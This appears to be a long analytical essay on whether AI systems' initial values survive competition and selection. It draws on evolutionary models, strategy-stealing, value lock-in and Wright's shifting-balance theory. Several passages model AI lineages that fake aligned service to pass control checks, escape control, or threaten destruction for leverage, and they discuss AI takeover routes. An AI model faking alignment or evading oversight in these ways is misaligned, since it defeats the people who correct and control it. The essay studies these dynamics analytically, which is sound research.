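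In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either provides a service to people, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or uses all of them to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call these actions "aligned" and "self-directed", terms that describe only behaviour, whatever the system's aims. A lineage's inherited policy is the share f of its copies that take the aligned action. Each cycle has a probability p of a failure that hits all copies at once.

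In the simplest case, people restore every aligned copy and no self-directed one, and AI systems cannot restore themselves. Leaving out constants, a failure multiplies the size of the lineage by f, and a normal cycle multiplies it by 1 − cf. Because growth compounds, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth,

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf).

A lineage's long-run growth rate is greatest at f = p/c, where f is the share of copies that take the aligned action, p is the share of cycles that bring a failure, and c is the share of resources the service uses. If 2% of cycles bring a failure and the service uses 5% of resources, selection favours a lineage in which 40% of the copies take the aligned action. A lineage in which no copies take it grows faster in normal cycles but disappears at the first failure.

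In practice people would make mistakes, and AI systems might be able to repair themselves. Let s be people's accuracy, so that they restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let h be the lineage's own capacity for restoration as a fraction of the human capacity. The favoured share is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1),

with zero and one as its limits. With the same failure rate and cost, and no self-repair, selection favours no alignment at all once accuracy falls to about 77.5%. (Restoring copies without regard to their behaviour counts as 50%.) Even with perfect accuracy, alignment disappears once self-repair reaches about 41% of human capacity. If the service costs 10% instead of 5%, these thresholds become about 85.5% and 20%.

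Lineages can cross the autonomy threshold by investing in their own repair. They can also cross it just by multiplying, if people can give only limited help and each copy's share of it shrinks.

For any fixed human behaviour, the model has only one outcome. The lineages with the fastest-growing value of f take over from any starting mix that includes them. Several outcomes appear only when Lo and Zhao let human behaviour evolve as well.

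### When checking pays only if others check

Some people in the model "target" their help by spending resources to evaluate AI behaviour and restoring copies accordingly. The rest help indiscriminately. Everyone may benefit from aligned AI, but people who target receive an extra benefit. As more people target, selection favours more alignment, and this extra benefit grows.

Suppose that people who target never make mistakes, and let σ be their share of the human population. With the earlier failure rate and cost, and no self-repair, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is

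f = 0.89 − 0.49/σ.

The aligned share, f, is zero until 55% of people target, and reaches 40% when everyone does. Suppose that targeting reduces people's growth rate by 0.1 per human generation and that the extra benefit raises it by 0.5f. Targeting then increases growth overall when f is above 0.2, which requires σ, the share of people who target, to be above 0.49/0.69, or 71%. If σ starts above that level, targeting spreads to everyone and some alignment lasts, but if it starts below, both targeting and alignment disappear. This example illustrates Lo and Zhao's Proposition 3 with invented numbers.

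The critical share also depends on how much AI activity affects people's lives, which Lo and Zhao call exposure. Exposure rises with the number of AI systems per person, and the extra benefit of targeting rises in proportion to exposure.

| Extra benefit if all AI behaviour were aligned | Critical share of people who target |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | None: targeting vanishes from any start |
| 0.3 | 88% |
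| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 62% |
| 2.0 | 58% |

The pace of AI growth can therefore determine the outcome. Suppose that 65% of people target at first and the extra benefit is 0.5f, so that the critical share is 71%. Targeting falls to 62.5% after three human generations and 61.4% after four. If exposure then suddenly doubles, the critical share drops to 62%. Targeting recovers if the doubling comes after three generations, but still dies out if it comes after four.

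Chance can also decide the outcome. In another version of the model, AI systems can restore themselves to some extent, and people's capacity to restore them grows with the human population. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same start. In 52% of them, selection came within ten human generations to favour enough alignment for people to survive. In one of these runs, five shared failures hit the AI systems in the first human generation and slowed their growth, which gave people time. In a run with only one early failure, AI grew too fast and the human population declined towards zero.

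### What the two outcomes depend on

Proposition 3 gives two outcomes only if people who target get a benefit that others do not. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, people who leave the checking to others always do better, and targeting vanishes from any starting point. The same happens if AI systems repair themselves too well, or if people's checks are so inaccurate that selection favours no alignment even when everyone checks.

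This second kind of failure could be common. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rates, costs and accuracies from ranges they considered illustrative, and assumed that AI could not repair itself. Selection favoured some alignment in only 7.9% of them, though restricting the draws to high accuracy raised this to 48.5%. If the accuracy in each draw is what people achieve when everyone targets, the other 92% of the full set have a single outcome, in which targeting disappears. The ranges are guesses, so these percentages are not real-world probabilities, but they suggest that the hopeful outcome needs fairly special conditions.

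No parameter values in Proposition 3 make universal targeting the only outcome, because targeting always has a cost and AI behaviour doesn't respond when almost nobody targets. A government could change this by paying people more to target than it costs them, and targeting would then spread from any starting share. Halving the cost in the example from 0.1 to 0.05 would lower the critical share from 71% to 62%, the same effect as doubling the extra benefit.

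The model's treatment of people is probably its least realistic part. In the model, targeting is a heritable trait that spreads through differences in population growth, over generations of 25 to 30 years. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real responses may depend on institutions and collective decisions. A threshold could still exist if firms and individuals copy whatever habits work, but the share of people who target could change within months, and a law requiring checks might push it past the threshold at once.

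### What control leaves behind

Lo and Zhao also examine what happens if people use their present control over AI systems to favour aligned ones and then lose it.

Even while control lasts, its penalties must be neither too light nor too heavy. In one of their examples, people reduce the copying of systems they classify as self-directed, but misclassify 10% of cases. Genuine service takes 10% of a system's resources, faking it takes 15%, and escaping control takes 20%. Genuine service wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's copies. A lighter penalty leaves offenders better off than honest systems. Under a heavier one, honest systems lose so many copies to misclassification that fakes outgrow them, and the fakes' behaviour becomes obvious only when control ends.

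Suppose control succeeds and leaves 99% of copies in a fully aligned lineage and 1% in a wholly self-directed one. People then help all AI systems indiscriminately. If aligned copies reproduce 5% less per AI cycle and there are 50 cycles per human generation, then, ignoring rare shared failures, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies is multiplied by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, each human generation. It falls from 99 to 7.6, then to 0.59 and 0.045, so the aligned lineage has 37% of the population after two human generations and 4% after three.

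If people already target accurately enough when control ends, some alignment survives. But the population still moves towards the share that selection favours, such as 40%, whatever mix control produced. For AI values alone, this result supports the view that competition erases the effect of the starting point. In Proposition 3, only the starting share of people who check what AI systems do has a lasting effect.

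That division is less sharp if AI behaviour changes slowly. Proposition 3 assumes that it adjusts at once to the favoured share. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after control ends, the adjustment typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, and on average at least 87% of AI behaviour was still aligned during the first. In the earlier example, 65% of people target and the critical share is 71%. If 87% of AI behaviour stays aligned for one human generation, the extra benefit of targeting is 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.435, far more than its cost of 0.1, and the share of people who target rises to about 72%, just above the critical share. Well-chosen AI values could therefore lead enough people to target to sustain some alignment, even though selection later removes much of the original alignment.

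### An early case for acting first

Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, argued for early action. They predicted that artificial organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design these organisms at first, but the organisms would reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin expected an initial partnership in which people redesigned the organisms to benefit both, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. Later the organisms might gain control of their own designs, which would make evolution much faster because deliberate improvements could pass straight to the next generation.

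Farmer and Belin argued that people should act before that point, because people will shape the organisms' "form and innate drives" at the outset. They worried most about military uses. Political forces already make it hard to agree on dismantling nuclear weapons, and if war machines could reproduce themselves, people might agree to dismantle them and still be unable to do it. Farmer and Belin thought that a war between artificial armies could leave behind life forms even more hostile than the people who built them, whereas organisms built for productive purposes might become wiser than humans.

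The war machines are a good reason to think that, after a bad start, people might be unable to get rid of what they had made. But the machines' descendants wouldn't necessarily stay warlike. Farmer and Belin stress that evolution eventually replaces everything and that no species has lasted for ever. For the first drives to matter in the long run, something has to keep selection from replacing them, and Farmer and Belin don't identify what that would be. Lo and Zhao's critical share might do this, but only if people establish both good initial drives and the habit of checking AI behaviour before the organisms can do without human help.

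## The view that starting values last because competition does not act on them

A third view is that competition may hardly act on values. An AI system's values determine what it wants resources for, and systems that want different things could still compete for those resources in the same way. The starting values would then last even though no peak or threshold protected them. If so, the argument that starting conditions have a lasting effect only if several stable outcomes exist would be wrong.

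### Copying the winning strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which people control 99% of resources and an AI with aims that nobody wanted controls 1%. If the people form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect the same final share. People can therefore expect to keep 99%.

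This reasoning, which Christiano takes from Jessica Taylor, depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that whatever the AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous that works about as well. The influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide how to use it later, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

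The usual example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Until it starts making them, it does what any ambitious agent would do: it earns money, builds computers and defends its property. An AI that works for people can do all of this too, though the money goes to someone else. The fitness landscape is therefore flat across values, even if it is very rugged across strategies.

The assumption compares groups of similar size, and Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategy more easily than the reverse. An agent that prefers partners who share its values, for example, finds more of them if its values are common. If such benefits are large, the initial shares don't persist. Suppose that each group's resources multiply every round in proportion to its share. The ratio between two groups is then squared each round, so a 60–40 split, which is a ratio of 1.5, becomes 2.25,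 then 5.06, then 25.6, and the larger group has 96% after three rounds. This competition has two stable outcomes, in which one group or the other holds everything, and the group that starts with more than half wins. The initial shares last on a flat landscape only if a group's growth rate depends on neither its values nor its size.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail but still considers it a good enough approximation to act on. He worries most that people may learn to build very capable AI before they can choose its aims. Building such an AI would then be a good strategy only for someone who wanted whatever it happened to want. It might also be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. And a 1% minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, a strategy the majority could not copy.

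Some failures of the assumption that competition does not act on values shift influence only once. Suppose an AI holds 1% of resources and spends all of it on influencing the long run, while people hold 99% and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI's 1% then competes against 9.9%, so it ends up with about 9% of the influence and stays there. An advantage that compounds has a much larger effect. Even 1% per generation eventually gives a small group nearly everything, though only after hundreds of generations. The assumption can therefore be a good approximation for planning the next few decades but a bad one for predicting the long run.

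### Competition among equals

Population genetics has an exact model of competition in which a trait makes no difference. In the Moran process, a population has a fixed size N. At each step, a random individual makes a copy of itself and a random individual dies. Suppose i of the N individuals hold value A, the rest hold value B, and the two types are otherwise identical. Their numbers change only by chance, which geneticists call drift, until one type makes up the whole population, which they call fixation.

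Eventually, everyone alive will descend from a single member of the original population. Each original member has the same chance, 1/N, of being that ancestor, so the probability that A takes over is i/N, its initial share. A value held by 99% of the population at the start has a 99% chance of eventually being held by everyone.

A's starting share therefore becomes its probability of eventually taking over the whole population. If the same history ran many times, A's average share would stay at 99%, but each run would end with A at either 100% or zero. This takes a very long time in a large population. From an even split, the average wait is about 0.69N generations in a population of N individuals, or about 690,000 generations for a million individuals, and the shares move slowly for most of that time.

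This kind of persistence differs from being in a basin of attraction because, on a flat landscape, every later accident has a lasting influence, just as the start does. If everyone in a large population follows norm B for failed deliveries and a tenth of them are converted to norm A, selection removes the converts, because A needs more than 40% to spread. In a neutral population that is evenly split, converting a tenth of the population from B to A makes the split 60–40. No force pushes it back, and A's chance of taking over is now 60%.

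Copying errors can also erase that influence, so neutral values last only if successors inherit them almost perfectly. Suppose each new copy has a 0.1% chance of switching from A to B or from B to A. Without selection, A's expected share falls from 99% to about 57% in 1,000 generations, and it approaches 50% from any starting share. If errors in one direction are more common, it approaches a different figure.

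The landscape must also be extremely flat. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection only if a type's fitness advantage is smaller than about 1/N, where N is the population size. If a type with 1% of the population reproduces 0.01% faster than the rest, its chance of taking over is 1.05% in a population of 1,000, hardly more than the 1% it would have with no advantage, but 63% in a population of a million. Companies can run AI systems in very large numbers, so differences between values that would be hard to detect in any test could still determine which values take over.

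### Values that seek only growth

In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that some values may have a compounding advantage. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats two different problems as one. In an arms race, or on the lake with the fish farms, competition leaves everyone worse off, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. But agents with good values might also lose because their rivals' values make the rivals better competitors, and those rivals may have no reason to agree to stop.

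His main example is an agent with the locust-like values that Assadi also worries about, which has no use for resources except to grow. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would rather not do this, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and it would willingly sign a treaty against burning galaxies. The locust would refuse because it wants to burn them. If both travel the same route and the first to arrive keeps each galaxy, being 1% faster could win the locust every galaxy on the way.

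More ordinary values might also put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, as Hendrycks argued about obeying the law. An agent that stops to reflect acts more slowly, and one that protects people has to defend something easily harmed.

A questioner objected that handicaps like these could hurt bad values as easily as good ones. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could pick the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, and actual competition might never produce it. But he also thinks competition pulls gradually toward such a rival, since an agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain a small edge. If he is right, fitness depends on values, and selection could reach locusts, or something like them, by small steps.

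The main reply is that defence may be easier than attack in space. If agents can hold on to what they have using few resources, a faster-growing rival eventually has nothing left to take. One commenter on the talk thought this about 80% likely, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains the physics of attacking another galaxy in a 2026 video based on an analysis by Beren Millidge. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. An attacker there would see targets here as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that moved unpredictably. A projectile could steer towards its target, but at 90% of the speed of light it would give the defenders up to 250,000 years' warning, and they would only have to nudge it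 off course. Wiblin expects the universe to settle into a stable state in which each galaxy belongs to whoever colonised it first.

This is a good reason to expect values to last after space is settled, but it doesn't help much before then. In Wiblin's account, a fairly short land grab determines almost the whole allocation, and a locust's extra speed would be an advantage during it. Commenters on Carlsmith's talk raised the same worry about a race to launch probes, which would penalise anyone who paused to think. They also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that could destroy everything it reached, so even a small group might ruin the universe for everyone else. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current military technology favours the attacker. Wiblin's defenders are spread across a galaxy and have had time to prepare, whereas everyone alive today is on or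 near one planet.

### The cost of faithful successors

Competition might act on values even if no agent is a locust, because some values are harder to pass on. An agent that needs its successors to share its exact aims has to test them, and it may avoid promising new designs that it can't verify. An agent that is content with almost any capable successor can do less testing and use more of those designs.

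Suppose a careful lineage devotes 2% of its resources each generation to checks and never produces a successor with different values. A careless lineage uses nothing on checks and loses 1% of its successors to other values. Relative to growth without losses, the number of agents with the founder's values is multiplied each generation by 0.98 in the careful lineage and by 0.99 in the careless one. The careless founder's values spread faster, even though only 37% of its descendants still hold them after 100 generations. If the checks took 0.5% of resources instead, the careful founder's values would spread faster. Selection therefore favours some amount of care, but not necessarily the maximum.

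One answer is that very advanced AI systems could check their successors using a negligible share of their resources, because they would have to work out the method only once and every later generation could use it. This may be right, but the successors would also be getting more complicated, and a method that works for one kind of mind may fail for the next. The disagreement is about whether the resources needed for checking shrink to almost nothing or grow along with the systems being checked.

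If it keeps pace, competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. Different starts could still lead to different values, because a landscape that is not flat can have several stable outcomes, as there were with the two norms for failed deliveries.

### Stopping the competition

Values can also last because someone stops the competition. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this technically feasible. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It calls a feature of society "locked in" once the feature's long-run future has gone from quite uncertain to much more predictable.

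The argument starts from the fact that computers can store detailed goals, and perhaps entire minds, with error correction that would keep them intact for millions of years. AI systems could then run an institution devoted to those goals, and the institution would no longer depend on people, who age, die and change their minds. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could detect and stop anyone who tried to build a rival.

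The hard part is keeping the AI systems loyal, because they have to learn about a changing world and learning might alter their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, and could take majority votes among copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the same new argument persuades all three. The institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, but in the extreme case it would have to stop all progress in philosophy.

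They argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they make exceptions for hostile aliens and for the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. They also suggest that values might stabilise without any dominant institution if no major technologies remained to be invented, people no longer died, anyone could cheaply give an AI system any goal, and AI systems competed equally well whatever their goals. The last condition is close to the strategy-stealing assumption and would make the fitness landscape flat. Cheap, reliable alignment would prevent most copying errors, so there would be almost no mutation.

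In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly against the worry that, short of human extinction, the effects of anything people do now will fade over time. Past societies changed constantly, but he thinks the main causes of change could disappear. People might live indefinitely, choose the preferences of the beings that succeed them and protect their own goals from change. A global concentration of power would remove outside rivals, and a lasting advantage for defenders would make rivals harmless. He expects this century to reduce the variance in how valuable the future might be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

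MacAskill adds that lock-in could begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Longer terms alone are not enough to achieve it. If each stage carries a 10% risk of losing power, the chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further stages. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of never losing power is about 81%.

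The economist Robin Hanson had already disputed an earlier version of this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and software needs constant repair. Hanson thinks a takeover would require one AI system to quickly leap far ahead of all others, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years.

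Hanson's examples show that immortality isn't enough, but an institution run by AI might be able to do the equivalent of restarting its founder to settle an argument, which a firm can't do. His doubt about the takeover is harder to answer. MacAskill's later essay describes routes that don't need a single dominant AI system, such as treaties between countries that AI systems enforce, or a leading country whose small advantage grows rapidly. Both are plausible, though neither has a precedent. Hanson's point about aliens matters less, since a value that lasts for a billion years has lasted by almost any standard. He also warns that a central power strong enough to restrain competition could itself freeze values, and sooner than competition would.

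Lock-in preserves the values in place when competition stops, which may differ greatly from the starting values. In the market with one hill, a contractor that starts by checking one tenth of its work checks three tenths after two steps, and one that starts at nine tenths checks seven tenths. If all change stops there, the difference between them lasts, even though the landscape has only one peak. If change stops after ten steps, both check six tenths, and where they started no longer matters. People who hope to preserve the first AI systems' values by ending competition would therefore have to end it early.

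| Case | Does the start persist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | No, though its effects may take very long to fade | Selection leads to the same peak from every start |
| Several peaks | Yes, but only through the basin in which the population began | Selection restores the population after small disturbances, while a large shock or drift can carry it into another basin |
| Flat | Yes, first as shares of the population and eventually as odds of taking over | Selection ignores the difference, but nothing reverses drift, copying errors or outside disturbances |
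| Competition halted | Yes, as far as its effects remain when competition stops | Those in control prevent any further displacement for as long as they keep their power and their goals |

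## Wright's shifting-balance theory and escape from a peak

On a landscape with several peaks, starting conditions matter only while the population stays in the basin where it began. How often populations escape is therefore as important as how many peaks there are. Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape, mainly wanted to explain how populations escape from a peak.

Wright (1931) set out his theory mathematically in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*. *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* recounts that he presented it in plainer terms to a congress of geneticists a year later. Wright saw that selection takes a population up the peak its basin leads to and then holds it there, even if a higher peak is close by, so he looked for a process of trial and error that would let a species keep moving to higher peaks.

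Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, illustrate the trap with two genes. Individuals with the dominant form of both genes are 25% fitter than those with the dominant form of neither, but those with only one are at most half as fit. Having neither dominant form and having both are separate peaks, as with the AI agents that lend and keep records.

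### Crossing, climbing and spreading

Wright's solution requires a large species that consists of many small groups, with only a little migration between them. It has three phases.

1. **Crossing.** In a small group, drift can outweigh selection for a while. By chance, one group's average fitness falls and the group ends up on the far side of a valley.
2. **Climbing.** Selection then takes that group up the new peak.
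3. **Spreading.** If the new peak is higher, the group produces more offspring and sends out more migrants. They bring the better combination of genes to neighbouring groups, and eventually the whole species has it.

The name "shifting balance" refers to the changing balance between drift, selection and migration. Wright got the idea partly from pedigrees of Shorthorn cattle. Breeders had kept small, inbred herds and occasionally brought in an outstanding bull from another herd, and the breed had improved greatly. Wright thought something similar might happen in nature. Coyne and colleagues object that nobody had bred a single large herd for comparison, so the improvement shows that selection worked but not that dividing the cattle into herds helped.

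### How steeply the odds of crossing fall

Wright worked out in 1941 how likely drift is to carry a group across a valley, and theorists including Russell Lande, Nicholas Barton and Brian Charlesworth extended his result in the 1980s. For a group of N individuals that each carry two copies of every gene, the rate of crossing is proportional to

(W₀ / W₁)^(2N),

where W₁ is the group's average fitness on its present peak and W₀ is its average fitness at the lowest point it must pass through. Other factors affect the rate too, but they change far more slowly with N.

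Suppose a gene has two forms. Individuals with two matching copies have a fitness of 1, and those with one copy of each form have a fitness of 0.9. Average fitness has two peaks, one for each form, and the valley between them is lowest where each form makes up half of all copies. There, half the individuals have mismatched copies, so average fitness is 0.95.

- For a group of 50, the factor is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.
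- For a group of 500, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

Making the group ten times larger makes the factor about 10²⁰ times smaller. A shallower valley makes the factor larger. If mismatched individuals had a fitness of 0.98 instead of 0.9, the factor for the group of 500 would be about 0.00004, which is small but no longer prohibitive. *The frequency of shifts between alternative equilibria* (1987) explains that the formula applies when crossings are rare. They are usually extremely rare once N times the fitness penalty for a mismatch exceeds about 10. With a fitness of 0.9, this product is 5 for the small group and 50 for the large one.

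The founder events that interested Mayr can also move a population across a fitness valley in one jump. Selection has almost no time to act during the founding, so the probability of crossing is the probability that the founders fall in the other peak's basin.

### Fisher's large populations

Ronald Fisher thought that Wright had solved a problem that species rarely have. In his view, selection steadily accumulates small improvements, and a large population is an advantage because drift interferes less. According to Discover's *Notes on Sewall Wright*, he thought there was usually enough migration between regions to treat a species as one large population. He also doubted that true peaks are common when many traits can vary. His dispute with Wright was lifelong and sometimes bitter, according to Genes to Genomes.

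On Fisher's view, a change in conditions may be enough to free a population that seems stuck. In the AI contractors' market with two hills, a contractor that checks two tenths of its work can't reach the higher peak at eight tenths, because fitness falls from 4 to 1 on the way. Suppose demand for quick, cheap drafts collapses for a few years, so that checking two, three or four tenths gives a fitness of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Fitness at five tenths is still 1, so every step towards it is now an improvement, and selection alone takes the contractor to eight tenths, where it stays when the old demand returns.

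A population may also be able to reach another peak without crossing a valley. Coyne and colleagues point out that the fossil record contains working intermediates between land mammals and whales, which would be hard to imagine without the fossils. And a valley between two living species doesn't mean that either of them ever crossed it. Suppose an ancestor has genes a and b. In one region A replaces a, in another B replaces b, and both changes are improvements. If A and B work badly together, hybrids between the two populations are unfit, even though each population's fitness has only increased. Both populations started from the same point, and they differ because of which mutation happened to arise first.

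### The evidence for each phase

By the 1990s the shifting-balance theory was in many textbooks. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, called it controversial but very popular and influential among biologists. Coyne and colleagues were the first to review it comprehensively. They looked for cases in which a population had crossed a valley against selection, climbed a higher peak and spread its new traits to other populations. They discussed six of the best-documented candidates, and three are especially useful here.

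One example is *Eichhornia paniculata*, a water plant in north-eastern Brazil. It has three types of flower, and in large populations selection keeps all three because each type has an advantage when rare. Very small populations often lose one type by chance, and researchers have seen this happen from one year to the next. Variants that fertilise themselves can then take over. This is fairly convincing evidence that drift can push a population off a peak. However, nobody knows whether the self-fertilising populations are fitter than the original populations, and there is no evidence that they spread into populations with all three types.

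Land snails provide evidence both of crossing a fitness valley by drift and of climbing to a new peak by selection. Snails whose shells coil in opposite directions have great difficulty mating, so the rarer direction is at a disadvantage. Yet many lineages have switched direction. Models suggest that drift could cause a switch in populations of fewer than about 20 breeding snails, a realistic size for snails. In at least one Tahitian species, though, selection probably caused the switch, because snails that coiled in the new direction avoided wasteful matings with a related species.

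The closest example of the whole process is the spread of *Wolbachia*, a microbe that fruit flies inherit from their mothers. Uninfected females have fewer offspring when they mate with infected males, but infected females do not, so infection is an advantage once it is common. Some offspring of infected mothers don't inherit the microbe, however, so the infection dies out if fewer than about 15% of flies have it. Coyne and colleagues think that a small group of founders probably exceeded this threshold by chance somewhere in California, after which the infection spread from one population to the next. But flies in a fully infected population are about 2% less fit on average than uninfected flies. The infection's threshold works much like the one between the two norms for failed deliveries, and its spread shows that a type can cross a threshold by luck and then become widespread without being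 better for the population.

None of the six cases shows all three phases leading to higher fitness. Coyne and colleagues doubt the spreading phase most, for several reasons.

- A gene that is useful on its own can pass through a barrier with a few migrants, but a combination that does badly when rare cannot. Even slight differences in population density can stop its advance.
- Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. It also makes it hard to bring together improvements that arose in different groups.
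- Drift works best in sparse populations at the edge of a species' range, and these usually receive more migrants than they send out.
- Fitter groups may not send out many more migrants, because food or territory often limits a population's size.

Migration also has to be moderate, because too much swamps a group that has just begun to cross the valley, and too little leaves the new combination where it arose. The strength of selection involves a similar tradeoff. According to *With a little help from my friends* (2017), mild selection helps a fitter combination appear, because more of the unfit intermediates survive, but it slows the combination's spread.

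### The reply and the later exchange

Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended Wright in 1998. In an earlier experiment with flour beetles, they had used the most productive groups to supply migrants to the least productive. Productivity rose well above that of control groups whose migration did not depend on productivity. Their reply drew on many other studies, which they thought showed that most species are subdivided, that genes interact, that some landscapes have several peaks and that selection can act on whole groups. They also argued that small populations can expose useful variation that stays hidden in large ones.

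Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000), in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?*, accept much of this but deny that it adds up to Wright's theory, which requires all of these forces to work together in a particular sequence. They think the beetle experiment shows only that selection among groups works. It did not include a population in which the experimenters selected the best individuals, so it cannot show that Wright's process is faster than selecting individuals.

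Coyne and colleagues make a similar objection to a study of hens. An experimenter kept sisters in cages of nine and bred from the cages with the most eggs. At first the hens injured and killed each other, but after six generations they were much less aggressive and laid almost as many eggs as unselected hens that lived alone. Wade and Goodnight had presented this as a case where group selection succeeded and selection of individuals had failed. Coyne and colleagues reply that the experimenter never tried selecting individuals.

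Peck, Ellner and Gould (1998) also defended the theory, using a computer simulation in which a better gene combination spread from one group across a grid of 49 groups. Coyne and colleagues reply that earlier theory already predicted this spread when migration is strong enough relative to selection. The simulation also assumed that one group had already crossed the valley, and strong migration makes such crossings less likely.

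The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Plutynski, in *Parsimony and the Fisher–Wright debate*, examines the critics' appeal to parsimony, the principle of preferring the simpler theory. Coyne and colleagues treat Fisher's process as the default and require proof that it could not have produced a given adaptation. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether Wright's theory explains most adaptation, as he believed it did. It is less useful for estimating how often populations cross valleys, because a completed crossing usually leaves no record of the unfit intermediates. The critics themselves expect that such crossings sometimes happen.

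Laboratory evolution gives Wright some support on a narrower point. In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (2008), small populations of an asexual organism reached a more varied set of peaks than large ones did. This variety was an advantage only where interactions between mutations were probably common. The experiment had no migration, so it did not test whether higher peaks spread between populations. There is good evidence that drift can push small populations off a peak, and nobody disputes that selection can take them up another. There is only weak evidence that higher peaks then spread through a species because they are higher.

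### A working shifting balance would erase the start

Wright described how a species can get trapped on a low fitness peak, which makes him an obvious authority for anyone who thinks that starting conditions last, but his theory was about how species escape. If all three phases worked well, a species would keep moving to higher peaks, and after long enough its position would depend little on where it began.

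The formula for crossing implies this even for a single isolated group. Over a very long time, the ratio of a group's time on peak 1 to its time on peak 2 approaches (W₁/W₂)^(2N), whichever peak it started on. If one peak is 1% higher than the other, a group of 50 eventually spends about 73% of its time on the higher peak, and a group of 500 spends more than 99.99%. But the starting peak matters until a group first crosses, and the larger group may take so long to cross that the long-run figure is irrelevant.

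Engineers deliberately use the same principle in simulated annealing, a search method in which a program makes random changes to a trial solution, always keeps improvements, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse. In the version that Coyne and colleagues describe, the program accepts a solution that is 5% worse with probability 0.95^(2N), where 2N is now a setting. At a setting of 10 it accepts about 60% of such changes, and at 100 only 0.6%. If the setting rises slowly enough, the program is certain to end at the best solution from any start. A developer could search for AI designs in this way, but nothing in a market adjusts the amount of randomness like this.

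Starting conditions therefore have a lasting effect only if traps are common and escapes are rare, a combination that neither Fisher nor Wright believed in. Fisher thought there were few real traps, while Wright thought there were many but that species regularly escaped them to higher peaks. On either view, the starting point has little lasting effect.

Coyne and colleagues' critique of Wright only partly supports this combination. They agree that all but the simplest models of evolution have several stable states, and they doubt that drift commonly moves populations between them. But they think populations often move between them in other ways, because conditions change or because there are routes around the valleys. Their argument suggests that drift is an unreliable way to leave a peak, but it doesn't show that populations stay on the peak they're on.

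### Small groups among AI systems

Applying this to AI requires deciding what counts as an individual. A million running copies of one model that a company always updates together count as one individual, because they cannot vary independently. The relevant population size, N, is the number of versions that people or programs can change and copy separately.

The closest match to Wright's groups would be many separate networks, such as those of hospitals or small firms. Each would run a few agents with their own instructions and memories. The agents would deal mostly with each other, and the network would occasionally copy a successful arrangement from elsewhere. Suppose that 5% of all agents use norm A for failed deliveries and the rest use norm B. In one large market, A dies out because it needs a share above 40% to spread. If new networks instead recruit agents at random and then trade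 only internally, the chance that A starts above this threshold is about 1 in 860 for a network of five agents, 1 in 16,000 for ten and 1 in 5 million for twenty. Among thousands of very small networks, A would therefore take over in a few, and every agent in those networks would earn 3 instead of 2.

Spreading would be easier for software than for animals in one respect, because someone can copy an agent with all its interacting traits, without sexual reproduction breaking up the combination. But the threshold still means that a few A agents fail when they join an established B network, and A spreads only if a network copies the whole arrangement or if successful networks start new ones.

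Several likely arrangements do not resemble Wright's groups:

- **One open market.** If thousands of independently varying agents all deal with each other, the population is too large for drift to cross any but the shallowest valleys.
- **Constant copying of the leader.** If every firm adopts the current best design within days, no group stays separate long enough to cross a valley.
- **Complete isolation.** Networks that never copy from each other might reach different peaks, but the better peaks could not spread.
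- **A few dominant models.** If three models each serve a third of the market and all use B, two developers that switch to A move its share from 0 to 67% at once. Such a change could easily erase the effect of the start, but without separate groups to compete there is no reason for it to favour the better norm.

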